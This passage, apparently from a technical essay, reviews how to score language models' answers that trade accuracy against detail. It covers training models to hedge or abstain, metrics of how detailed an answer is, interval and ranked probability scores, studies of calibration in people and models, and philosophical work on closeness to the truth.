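Most of the training questions were about when and where well-known people were born or died. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the target was the most detailed answer that at least 16 of the replies supported. If the 20 replies gave different days in 1879, the target was "1879". If the replies agreed on nothing, the target was "I don't know". This step did not use the correct answer, because the aim was to teach each model to state what its replies already agreed on, not to teach it new facts.

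Each model therefore got its own targets. LFM, the smallest model, had roughly 3,400 targets, of which 89 were exact days and 748 were "I don't know". Gemma, the largest, had about 4,300, of which 1,318 were exact days and 105 were "I don't know".

A small second set of questions came from GRANOLA QA and covered other subjects, such as company founders. For these, Ellinger and Groh did use the correct answers. They checked whether the model gave each one a higher probability than 20 wrong alternatives of the same kind, under three wordings of the question. The target was the most detailed answer that passed, as long as every broader answer passed too.

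The table gives each model's average score on people it had not trained on, with accuracy in brackets. Accuracy counts any correct answer, however broad, and treats "I don't know" as not correct. "Merged replies" is DRAG with 20 replies. "Best fixed cap" cuts all the untrained model's answers back to the same level of detail, such as the year. Ellinger and Groh chose the level that scored best on the test itself, so it is a demanding comparison.

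| | Untrained | Merged replies | Best fixed cap | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | −0.74 (14%) | −0.36 (9%) | 0.03 (87%) | 0.03 (56%) |
| Ministral, dates | −0.24 (38%) | −0.33 (23%) | 0.15 (75%) | 0.30 (70%) |
| Qwen, dates | 0.20 (61%) | 0.36 (71%) | 0.29 (84%) | 0.38 (70%) |
| Gemma, dates | −0.03 (50%) | 0.20 (63%) | 0.30 (83%) | 0.16 (63%) |
| LFM, places | −0.34 (31%) | −0.35 (31%) | −0.08 (59%) | 0.10 (48%) |
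| Ministral, places | −0.12 (44%) | 0.17 (43%) | −0.04 (64%) | 0.05 (32%) |
| Qwen, places | −0.19 (40%) | 0.18 (54%) | −0.08 (61%) | 0.12 (65%) |
| Gemma, places | 0.19 (59%) | 0.20 (54%) | 0.19 (59%) | 0.17 (61%) |

The fixed cap gives the highest accuracy on dates for all four models, but training gives the three smaller ones a higher score. Qwen was right 84% of the time when every date was cut back to the year, and 70% of the time after training. But the cap also removed days that Qwen knew, so each right answer earned at most 0.539 points. The best cap for LFM was the century. LFM then got 87% of dates right, but each right answer earned only about 0.18 points, and its errors lost nearly as many points in total as its right answers earned.

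Training's advantage over the cap is less certain than it appears in the table. LFM's scores on dates with training and with the cap differ by only 0.001. The 95% intervals for the difference exclude zero in only three of the six comparisons that favour training (Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places). However, a cap requires a known ladder of levels, which exists for dates and places but not for most questions.

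On places, the merging method did better than training for Ministral and Qwen, but it required 20 replies to every question. It lowered Ministral's score on dates.

### Where the gains came from

Ellinger and Groh also report the scores without the error penalty. The difference between the two versions is the share of wrong answers, so readers can work out what each model did with the date questions.

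| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average points per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, untrained | 14% | 86% | under 1% | 0.87 |
| LFM, trained | 56% | 14% | 30% | 0.32 |
| Ministral, untrained | 38% | 61% | under 1% | 0.98 |
| Ministral, trained | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.57 |
| Qwen, untrained | 61% | 39% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Qwen, trained | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Gemma, untrained | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0.92 |
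| Gemma, trained | 63% | 36% | 2% | 0.82 |

Before training, the models almost always answered and nearly always gave the full date. LFM did so even though it was wrong six times out of seven. After training, the three smaller models gave broader answers or declined to answer, and they made far fewer errors. Gemma also gave somewhat broader answers but still almost never declined.

On places, some of the improvement came mainly from declining to answer. Trained Ministral was right 32% of the time, wrong 6% of the time and gave no answer to the other 62%. Without the error penalty, training would have lowered its score on places from 0.44 to 0.11. Training raises that score only if a wrong answer loses more than about two-thirds of a point. Without the penalty, training lowers the score on places for all four models, and on dates for Qwen. GRANOLA's rule doesn't penalize errors, so a developer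 who used it to score these models could reasonably conclude that the training had failed on places.

One ablation with LFM shows the same conflict between accuracy and score. When the researchers left the "I don't know" examples out of training, accuracy on dates in the development set rose from 64% to 79%, but the score fell from 0.08 to 0.01.

Another comparison helps rule out the possibility that any extra training on short, tidy answers would have worked. Ellinger and Groh trained LFM on its own single best reply to each question, rewritten in the same style but with all its detail kept. LFM's score on dates fell slightly, to −0.76, whereas training on the answers its replies had in common raised it to 0.04.

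### Why Gemma gained less

Gemma's score on places fell slightly after training, from 0.19 to 0.17, though a difference that small could be chance. Instructing it to give a broader answer when unsure worked better than training, with a score of 0.33. Training improved its score on dates, but cutting its answers back to the year would have produced a score almost twice as high.

A likely reason is that Gemma is often consistent when it is wrong. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but Gemma gave 1898 in all 20 replies and still gave that year after training. The method assumes that answers a model repeats are usually right, and for Gemma the 80% agreement threshold was probably too low. On the development questions, the date targets would have scored 0.26 with that threshold and 0.36 if all 20 replies had to agree, although the stricter rule also left some questions without a target.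 Ellinger and Groh used the same threshold for every model and didn't retrain Gemma with a higher one.

The problem was worse on the four kinds of question that Ellinger and Groh had left out of training, such as who wrote a book or who owns a company. Before this training, Gemma answered 25% of these questions correctly and 24% incorrectly, and declined 51%. Afterward, it answered 36% correctly and 61% incorrectly, and declined only 3%. Even if every right answer were worth a full point, its average score would have fallen from about 0.02 to −0.25.

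These questions had no ranked levels of detail for assigning points, so Ellinger and Groh compared answers from the trained and untrained versions of each model in pairs. They preferred a correct answer to "I don't know", "I don't know" to a wrong answer, and the more detailed of two correct answers. For the three smaller models, the trained version won more pairs. For Gemma, the untrained version won 47–49% of the pairs and the trained one 14%, mostly because the trained version gave false answers where the untrained one had said "I don't know".

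This way of comparing answers greatly overrates uninformative ones. A stock sentence such as "*Henriade* was written by an author" is always true, and it won more often than it lost against every model, trained or not. A score based on information would give it almost no credit, which is a good reason to prefer such a score where one is available.

There is better evidence that the models learned to relate detail to confidence. Ellinger and Groh measured the untrained model's confidence by the average log-probability of the words in its answer, then compared the least confident quarter of questions with the most confident quarter. The odds that training had made an answer broader were 1.3 to 11 times as high in the least confident quarter for every combination of model and dataset, including those with Gemma. A model can therefore learn to give less detail when it is less confident and still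 make too many errors, if its confidence is too high to begin with.

### Teaching more detail with InFact

A model can also answer too vaguely, by saying "the United States" when it knows the city. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) aims to correct this. It uses lists like those in GRANOLA QA, but a correct answer at position j earns 1/√j, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining to answer earns 0. The second answer on a list earns 0.71, the third 0.58 and the fourth 0.50.

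In the first stage of training, the model answers each question. If its answer is correct but could have been more specific, it trains on a correct answer one level more detailed. If its answer is wrong, it trains on "I don't know". In the second stage, the model learns to prefer the possible answers that the reward above ranks higher.

For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on GRANOLA QA rose from 61.1% to 74.8% and informativeness from 53.4 to 64.2. Cohen and colleagues report no trade-off between the two. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 53.5% to 70.1%, but the share of all questions that the model got right fell from 53.5% to 47.2% because it declined some that it used to answer correctly.

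The reward may also teach models to treat longer answers as more informative. Cohen and colleagues suspect this because, in 13% of the 200 mistakes they examined, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original model's. The first stage also supplies details the model may not know, which could encourage it to invent details elsewhere. Ellinger and Groh avoided this for dates and places by building their targets from the model's own replies.

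### Judging detail without a list

Most questions don't come with a list of correct answers at different levels of detail. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the level of detail from the words alone. Their program places each name or phrase on a map of concepts, with general ones near the centre and specific ones further out. It then converts the position into a score from 0 to 100, where lower means more detailed. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing "San Diego" with "California" raises the score to 40, and replacing it with "the United States" raises it to 55.

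Granuscore ordered 89% of pairs correctly when both answers came from the same GRANOLA QA list, and 84% when they came from any two lists. The second task is hard partly because the lists are inconsistent with one another. For example, "England" appears 487 times in the data, at several levels of detail.

Ellinger and colleagues then scored the level of detail in six models' answers to 16,689 questions, with lower scores meaning more detail. Wrong answers were more detailed on average than right ones (66.0 against 69.6). This fits the idea that models go wrong by being too specific, but the difference may also come from the questions. The correct answers to questions the models got wrong were much more detailed than the correct answers to questions they got right (45.8 against 59.4), and exact facts are harder to know.

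Ellinger and colleagues did not compare Granuscore directly with human judgments. Ellinger and Groh later did, using 200 pairs of answers that two annotators compared, and found poor agreement. On the pairs that people could put in order or call equal, Granuscore's agreement with the final human labels was 0.26 on Cohen's κ (kappa), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Counting words did better, at 0.38. Combining Granuscore with word count gave 0.48, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Luna reached 0.57.

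The annotators often disagreed. For each of the 200 pairs, they could say that one answer was more detailed, that both were equally detailed, that the two couldn't be compared, or that at least one declined to answer. Working separately, they gave the same verdict in 68% of pairs, with a κ of 0.55. Even after discussing their disagreements, they judged 21 pairs impossible to compare. "1879" is clearly more detailed than "the 1870s", but it is less clear whether "a Scottish novelist" is more detailed than "a man who wrote thrillers". This uncertainty affects any score that rewards detail on open questions.

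### What a ladder of levels leaves out

Dates and places avoid most of these disagreements, but the grader can only check as much detail as the reference contains. If Wikidata records only the year of someone's birth, a model that gives the correct day gets −1, because the grader can't confirm it. Ellinger and Groh expect this to be uncommon for famous people, but they haven't checked how complete the records are. The problem would be worse for obscure people, for whom a model that adapts its level of detail should be most useful.

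The right points also depend on the reader. Ellinger and Groh's reader starts with a range of 1,000 years. For someone who already knows the century, a correct year is worth 0.44, and naming the day is the better choice above 72% confidence instead of 77%. For someone who already knows the year, "1879" is worth nothing, so naming the day is better above 50%. Readers differ even more in how much an error matters to them. An engraver might regard a wrong day on a plaque as nine times as bad as a right one is good, which would raise the 77% threshold to 95%. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some users may prefer less detail, but they train for the most informative correct answer. A single set of points can't suit all of these people, though a developer could let the user choose the penalty for errors.

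The ladder also doesn't cover answers such as "either 1879 or 1880". Because this answer leaves two possible years, it should earn 0.485 under Ellinger and Groh's own formula if one of them is right, more than "the 1870s" would. But their system can't evaluate conflicting alternatives and still counts them as an attempt to answer, so the reply scores −1.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats an answer as a set of possibilities. A precise answer is a small set, a vague one is a larger set, and "I don't know" is the set of all possibilities. The method samples many answers, starts with the most common one and adds others that are close to it. If a model's most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often. A language model then writes a claim that covers the set. Tests on other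 questions determine how large the set must be for such claims to be true often enough. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) uses a related idea to replace doubtful claims in long texts with broader ones.

A ladder of fixed levels also scores neighbouring dates on either side of a boundary as if they were unrelated. If someone was born on 1 January 1880, the answer "31 December 1879" is off by one day but loses a point, just as "1612" would. "The 1870s" also loses a point, while "the nineteenth century" gains 0.18. A numerical range centred on the model's best guess would not depend on where calendar periods begin and end.

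## Numerical answers and ranges

When answers are numbers, a tester can measure closeness directly. The heating value of coal coke is 24.8, so an answer of "24.9" is off by 0.1 and "248" is off by 223.2. A tester can turn these gaps into a score in several ways, and an unsure model may have to answer differently under each.

### The answer each score rewards

Suppose a model has to name the year someone was born. It assigns a probability of 40% to 1879, 30% to 1885 and 30% to 1900. The table shows how three answers would do on average, with the best result in each column in bold.

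| Answer | Chance of an exact match | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | **40%** | 8.1 | 143.1 |
| 1885 | 30% | **6.9** | 81.9 |
| 1887 | 0% | 7.7 | **77.5** |

Exact match rewards the mode, the most likely value. Absolute error rewards the median, the value with half the probability on each side. Squared error rewards the mean, which is about 1887 here because squaring gives so much weight to the large possible error at 1900.

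Under squared error, the best answer can be one to which the model assigns zero probability. If the model assigns 50% each to 1900 and 1950, answering 1925 gives a squared error of 625 either way, while answering 1900 or 1950 gives 1,250 on average. Absolute error doesn't discourage 1925 either, since every year from 1900 to 1950 has the same average error of 25. Exact match does, because 1925 would get no credit. According to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching, 2021), exact match is essentially the only score for counts that always makes the most likely value the best answer. A tester who wants that value therefore can't also give credit for near misses.

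A model that isn't told the scoring method can score badly despite having good information. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process behind the values and always forecast the mean. Another, the "pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who gave the median instead had an absolute error of 0.86.

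The pessimist also won on percentage error, which divides the gap by the correct value. A forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but any percentage too high, so this score rewards very low answers. Gneiting recommends that testers either announce the score in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or median, instead of just asking for a "best estimate".

### Scoring a range

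A single number doesn't show how unsure a model is, but a range with a stated confidence does. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the correct answer, and a calibrated model's 90% ranges have 90% coverage. But a model can easily fake good coverage, for example by giving extremely wide ranges for nine questions and an extremely narrow one for the tenth.

The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler studied in 1972, prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from l to u, stated with confidence 1 − α, it is

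(u − l) + (2/α) × miss

where the miss is the distance from the correct answer to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the range contains it. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, α is 0.1, so each year of a miss costs as much as 20 years of width. These are the scores of four possible ranges for Einstein's birth year, 1879:

| 90% range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1878–1882 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
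| 1880–1884 | 4 | 1 | 24 |
| 1860–1890 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1881–1885 | 4 | 2 | 44 |

A narrow range that misses the answer by one year scores higher than a 30-year range that contains it, but a narrow range that misses by two years scores lower.

Because of the factor of 20, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its range honestly. Suppose it raises the upper end of its range by one year. This always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 if the correct answer lies above the range. The change is therefore worthwhile as long as the answer has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being above the range. The same argument applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side and contains the answer with 90% probability.

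When correct answers differ greatly in size, errors on questions about millions can outweigh errors on questions about tens. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids this by taking logarithms of the correct answer and both ends of the range before scoring. A range from 100 to 200 then has the same width as one from 1 million to 2 million. The score remains proper, because the logarithm doesn't change which values lie below or above the range. The method only works for positive quantities, though, and it can change which of two answers counts as closer. If the correct number is 100, an answer of 10 is closer than 200 on the ordinary scale (off by 90 rather than 100), but 200 is much closer on the logarithmic scale (off by a factor of 2 rather than 10).

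### Scoring probabilities for every possible number

A model can give more detail than a range by assigning a probability to every possible number. The ranked probability score evaluates such a forecast by adding up squared gaps:

RPS = Σₖ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

Here Fₖ is the probability the model gives to the answer being k or less, and Oₖ is 1 if the correct answer is k or less and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the correct answer is 8. If a model puts all its probability on 7, Fₖ differs from Oₖ only at k = 7, where the difference is 1, so its score is 1. If a model puts all its probability on 1, Fₖ differs from Oₖ by 1 at every k from 1 to 7, so its score is 7. The ordinary Brier score, added up over all the possible numbers, is 2 for both models.

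The ranked probability score is also proper. Each term is the Brier score for the question "Is the answer k or less?", and the model gets its best expected score on each term by reporting its true probability. Reporting its true probabilities throughout therefore gives the best expected total.

For quantities that can take any value, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) replaces the sum with an integral. It also equals

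CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the correct answer and X and X′ are two independent draws from the model's forecast. The first term is the forecast's average distance from the answer, and the second gives some of that back if the forecast admitted it was uncertain. If the model puts all its probability on one number, the second term is zero and the score is just the absolute error.

Under the CRPS, a model that considers 1900 and 1950 equally likely has no reason to answer 1925. Reporting 50% for each scores 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 whichever is correct, while claiming certainty of 1925 scores 25 and claiming certainty of 1900 scores 25 on average. The CRPS also separates forecasts that the Brier and logarithmic scores treat alike. If someone was born in 1879, a model that puts 40% on 1879 and 60% on 1880 scores 0.36, while one that puts the 60% on 1780 scores 35.64.

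A score that is sensitive to distance can give results that some people would reject. Suppose the correct answer is again 8, and a cautious model spreads its probability evenly over the numbers from 1 to 15. Its ranked probability score is 1.24, which is worse than the 1 that a model gets for being certain of 7, even though the second model gave the correct answer zero probability. The logarithmic score would give that model an infinite penalty. Most statements don't lie along a number line, and philosophers disagree about whether a proper score can reward closeness for them.

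### Why people prefer narrow ranges

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) provides some of the best evidence on how people weigh accuracy against detail. In three studies, participants ranked estimates in order of preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. About 90% said the first estimate was better, although only the second contained the answer.

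To explain such preferences, Yaniv and Foster proposed a model that adds a measure of accuracy to a measure of informativeness. Accuracy depends on the normalized error, which is the distance from the correct answer to the middle of the range, divided by the range's width. "120–140" and "130–132" are both centred almost 30 below the correct number of UN members, but their normalized errors are about 1.5 and 14. The second error is much larger because the range is much narrower. Informativeness depends only on the width. Widening a range reduces its normalized error but makes it less informative.

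A simple score of this kind, with lower values better, would be

|t − m| / g + k ln g

where t is the correct answer, m is the middle of the range, g is its width and k is how much the reader values detail. For the UN question, "140–150" scores 1.4 + 2.3k and "50–300" scores 0.06 + 5.5k, so the narrow estimate wins if k is above about 0.4. Under this score, someone who expects to be off by an average of E should give a range of width E/k. If k is 0.6 and their uncertainty follows a bell curve, that range has only about a 49% chance of containing the answer.

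The interval score, where lower is better, can also favour the narrow wrong estimate. If both are 90% ranges, "140–150" scores 190 (its width of 10 plus a penalty of 20 × 9 for missing by 9) and "50–300" scores 250. If they are 95% ranges, the penalty doubles, so "140–150" scores 370 and the wide estimate does better with 250. The participants saw no stated confidence, so their choice doesn't conflict with proper scoring.

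They may also have been judging the source of the estimate rather than the estimate itself. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) briefly describes an earlier study in which people imagined being a senator and chose which of two aides to consult in future. One aide had estimated federal education spending at $20–40 billion and the other at $18–20 billion, when the correct figure was $22.5 billion. Someone who says "140–150" when the number is 159 probably knows more about the UN than someone who says "50–300", so it makes sense to prefer the first person's next estimate. *When wrong predictions provide more support than right ones* (McKenzie and Amin, 2002) makes a similar case for bold predictions.

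Other readers may care more about whether the answer falls inside the range. *Boundary effect perceived post hoc accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) suggests that people see an outcome just outside a range as a different kind of error from one just inside it. If so, a forecaster could look more accurate just by giving a wider range.

### How wide people make their own ranges

*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) studied the people giving the estimates. Three groups of 43 or 44 respondents answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group chose from scales with different levels of detail, such as a decade or a century, and answered as if a friend had asked. The second gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer. The third gave a best guess and a margin of error.

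The ranges contained the correct answer 55% of the time in the first group, 43% in the second and 45% in the third. The first group's figure drops to 46% without the answers that covered the whole scale and so couldn't be wrong. Asking for 95% confidence did not produce significantly wider ranges than asking for a casual answer.

Wider ranges still tended to go with larger errors. For a typical respondent, the correlation between width and error size was 0.71–0.82 on a logarithmic scale. Yaniv and Foster argue that people use width to signal roughly how far off they expect to be. Someone who names a decade is likely to be within two decades of the answer, and in the first group errors exceeded ten times the width only 1.8% of the time. A listener who knows this can make good use of ranges that contain the answer only half the time.

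This explains everyday estimates better than it explains the second group's, because those respondents had been told to aim for 95%. Anyone who relied on their ranges would have been badly misled. One possible reason is that the task didn't reward them for giving honest widths. A commenter on the online essay *The case for overconfidence is overstated* makes this complaint about most such studies. The commenter adds that rewarding accuracy encourages wider ranges, while rewarding narrowness raises the question of how much to reward it. The interval score settles this by fixing the penalty for a miss relative to the penalty for width. It can remove the incentive to misreport, but it can't help people who misjudge their own uncertainty.

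People also give narrow ranges when they know little about a question. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that such respondents often gave an answer they weren't confident in, because a range wide enough to be safe would have been uninformative. Letting them answer "don't know" gave them an alternative.

### Language models' ranges on estimation questions

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do better. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and the model gives a range of exponents. They used 500 questions for testing and another 500 to work out corrections.

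Ranges requested at 99% confidence contained the correct answer about 65% of the time on average. For GPT-4o mini, this share hardly changed with the confidence requested. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini's own ranges and for two ways of improving them.

| Confidence requested | Coverage, own ranges | Coverage, from probabilities | Score, own ranges | Score, from probabilities | Score, after widening |
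|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The scores are interval scores, so lower is better. They can't be compared across rows, because missing by one power of ten adds 20 points to the score at 90% confidence and 200 at 99%.

The method "from probabilities" builds a range from the probability the model assigns to each possible exponent, instead of asking the model for a range. It starts with the most likely exponent and adds others in order of probability until their total probability reaches the target. At 90% confidence, this raised coverage from 63% to 85% but made the interval score worse, because the penalties for the extra width and the remaining misses outweighed the gain from containing the answer more often.

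The other method, conformal prediction, widens the model's ranges by an amount learned from the 500 separate questions. For each one, Epstein and colleagues measured how far the correct answer fell outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if the answer was inside. For a 90% target, they found the distance that about 90% of these questions did not exceed, then moved both ends of every test range outward by that distance. This brought coverage close to the target for all three main models and reduced their average interval score by 25% at 90% confidence and 59% at 99%.

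The corrected ranges may still be too wide to be useful. A model would get the same score of 109 if its ranges never missed but each covered 109 powers of ten. Some correct answers are extreme, since the test allows anything from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰, so a few huge misses may account for much of the score. The correction also adds the same amount to every range, whether the question is easy or hard. Its guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, so a model that met the target on Science Olympiad questions could miss it on questions about company profits.

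Epstein and colleagues suggest that each answer a model gives reflects only part of its distribution over possible values and leaves out the unlikely ones, which would explain why coverage levels off. If they are right, asking the same question many times and taking a low value from the lower ends and a high value from the upper ends would recover the full range. But the flat coverage also fits a simpler explanation, that the models mostly ignore the percentage in the instructions.

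### Newer models

FermiEval's models were small and are now old. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 larger, more recent models on 1,000 questions about figures that would appear in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's silver shortage. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles and gave a 90% range for each answer. The table shows the coverage of some of these models.

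| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

All 11 models fell short of 90% coverage, though newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company. The models had higher coverage than the students who aimed for 95%, but the students answered different questions and couldn't look anything up. Some of the models' questions also tested recall more than forecasting. One asked how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide by 2035, a figure negotiators had settled in November 2024.

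Coverage depended heavily on the size of the answer. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Like the students, the models gave wider ranges when they were further off, but the ranges still weren't wide enough.

Coverage and the interval score sometimes ranked models differently. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4 but had a clearly better interval score on the logarithmic scale, because its ranges were better placed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges that still missed about a third of the answers, so overconfidence was only part of its problem.

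Stating the confidence level in the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions asked for a range without a percentage, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and its score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost the same pattern. More reasoning helped some models, raising Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium reasoning effort.

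In a separate comparison at 80%, 90% and 95% confidence, the share of models' ranges that contained the correct answer fell further short of the target as the confidence level rose. Yet the interval scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved at the higher levels. A calibrated model's average score gets worse as the level rises, because misses are penalized more and the ranges have to be wider. These two models' scores could improve only because their ranges at the lower levels were much too narrow.

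The shortfall also appears in data analysis, as well as in estimating facts and forecasting the news. *CausalDS* (2026) asked AI agents to analyse data and give 95% ranges for the size of a causal effect. Every model's coverage was below 95% on both exams, although one exam had only seven such questions per run. The model with the best coverage on that exam did not have the best overall score.

### How much to widen

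Someone who knows that a source's ranges are too narrow can simply widen them. For one's own guesses, the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) suggests multiplying the width of the first range that comes to mind by 1.5 to get a 50% range, then tripling that width to get a 95% range. For positive quantities, the post advises doing this on a logarithmic scale. A first guess of 200–260 million for the population of the United States would then become a 95% range of about 126–411 million.

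The right factor is hard to know in advance. In the 1997 study, the median respondent in the 95% group would have needed to make every range 17 times as wide to reach 95% coverage, and even the best respondent needed a factor of 5. If their errors had followed a bell curve, going from 43% to 95% would have taken a factor of only about 3.5. The actual factors were larger because a few ranges were very far from the correct answer. Widening every range enough to fix those would make the others nearly useless. For example, at a factor of 17, the range for the US population would extend below zero.

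A model that widened only the ranges that were too narrow would do much better than one that widened them all. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest training models with the interval score as the reward. Training on the Brier score alone creates an incentive to give deliberately wrong answers, which the interval score would avoid. With the interval score, the model can't choose an easier event to forecast, because the correct number stays the same whatever range it gives. It can improve its score only by giving a range that is narrower, better placed or closer to its true uncertainty, so the reward doesn't need a separate term for correctness.

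## The philosophical dispute over scoring closeness to the truth

The ranked probability score can reward a near miss because numbers are ordered. For claims without such an order, philosophers first had to define closeness to the truth. More recently, they have argued about whether a proper score, under which reporting one's actual confidence gives the best expected score, can reward closeness.

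### Popper's definition

Karl Popper wanted to explain how science could progress through a series of theories that were all false. In 1963 he proposed comparing theories by what follows from them. Theory A is at least as close to the truth as theory B if A has every true consequence that B has, and no false consequence that B lacks. A is closer if it also has a true consequence that B lacks, or lacks a false one that B has.

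The definition gives sensible results for true answers. The solar system has eight planets, and "eight" is closer to the truth than "fewer than ten" because it has all the same true consequences and more. But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another.

Suppose that A and B are both false, and that A has a true consequence t that B lacks. Since A is false, it has some false consequence f. The statement "t and f" is false and follows from A. It doesn't follow from B, because otherwise t would too. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, and therefore isn't closer to the truth than B under Popper's definition.

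Removing a falsehood doesn't help either. Suppose B has a false consequence g that A lacks. The statement "either f is false or g is true" is true because f is false, and it follows from B because g does. It doesn't follow from A. If it did, A would also imply g, because A implies f. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

When the correct answer is eight, Popper's definition can't rank the answers "nine" and "twenty", though anyone would say that "nine" is closer. The definition fails because each answer implies a true statement that the other doesn't. "Nine" implies "fewer than fifteen", and "twenty" implies "either eight or twenty".

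Many later philosophers started from distances between possibilities instead. "Nine" is 1 away from the truth and "twenty" is 12 away. Vague answers are harder to place because they cover several possibilities, and Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, reviews several ways of combining the distances, each with its own drawback:

- Taking the nearest possibility gives "any number at all" the same perfect score as "eight".
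- Taking the average distance ranks "eight, nine or twenty" (average 4.3) ahead of "eight or twenty" (average 6), although both are true and the second is more informative.
- Adding up the distances ranks "twenty" (12) ahead of "nine or twenty" (13), although the second answer at least allows for nine.

Under all the distance-based measures that Oddie reviews, if an answer covers several possibilities, the one nearest the truth is at least as close to it as the whole answer. If nine is nearer the truth than twenty, then "nine" is at least as close as "nine or twenty". Oddie calls this principle Weak Proximity, and his argument against proper scores depends on extending it from answers to degrees of belief.

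### Equal confidence in different falsehoods

Scores for confidence have a similar difficulty with false beliefs. The philosopher James Joyce described it in a 1998 passage that Oddie quotes. Suppose Copernicus was exactly as confident that the earth's orbit is a circle as Kepler was that it is an ellipse. Both were wrong, because the moon and the other planets pull the earth slightly off an elliptical path. A score that depends only on confidence and whether the claim is true would be the same for both men, although Kepler was obviously closer to the truth.

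Joyce thought such a score could still rank Kepler first if it covered all of each man's beliefs. Someone who believes the orbit is an ellipse will also believe many truths that someone who believes it is a circle will miss, such as that the earth's distance from the sun changes with the seasons.

Oddie tests this reply on a small example. Tomorrow will be either hot or cool and either rainy or dry, which makes four possible states. Suppose it turns out hot and rainy. "Hot and dry" and "cool and rainy" each get one thing wrong, while "cool and dry" gets both wrong. These four states allow 15 different statements, not counting contradictions, including "hot", "rainy", "not both hot and rainy" and "hot if and only if rainy".

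Someone certain of "hot and dry" and someone certain of "cool and dry" are each right about 7 of the 15 statements and wrong about 8. The second person is wrong about "hot" but right about "hot if and only if rainy", which the first gets wrong. Counting every statement equally therefore brings back Popper's problem. Joyce's reply works only if some statements, such as those about the seasons, count for more than others.

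Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had suggested just that in 2006. They gave each statement a weight in the Brier score:

score = Σⱼ λⱼ(qⱼ − yⱼ)²

Here qⱼ is the person's probability for statement j, yⱼ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the weights λⱼ add up to 1. Greaves and Wallace proposed high weights for statements that describe a set of "close" states. "Hot" is such a statement, because the two hot states differ only in rain. "Hot if and only if rainy" is not, because it groups two states that have nothing in common. If only "hot", "rainy" and their opposites count, certainty of "hot and dry" gets a penalty of 0.5 and certainty of "cool and dry" gets a penalty of 1, which is the intuitive order. The score stays proper as long as the weights don't depend on which state is true, because each term is a Brier score with a fixed weight.

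### Oddie's Proximity principle

Oddie argues that weighting fixes the ranking only for people who are certain. For everyone else, he proposes a version of Weak Proximity for degrees of belief. Under this principle, a person who spreads her belief over a set of possible states should not become less accurate if she moves all of it to the state in that set nearest the truth.

The table shows three scores for each of four people whose beliefs all rule out the true state, hot and rainy. Each figure is an average over the statements that count, and lower is better.

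| Belief | Brier, all 15 statements | Brier, only "hot" and "rainy" | Absolute gap, only "hot" and "rainy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of hot and dry | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Certain of cool and dry | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half on hot and dry, half on cool and rainy | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A third on each of the three false states | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

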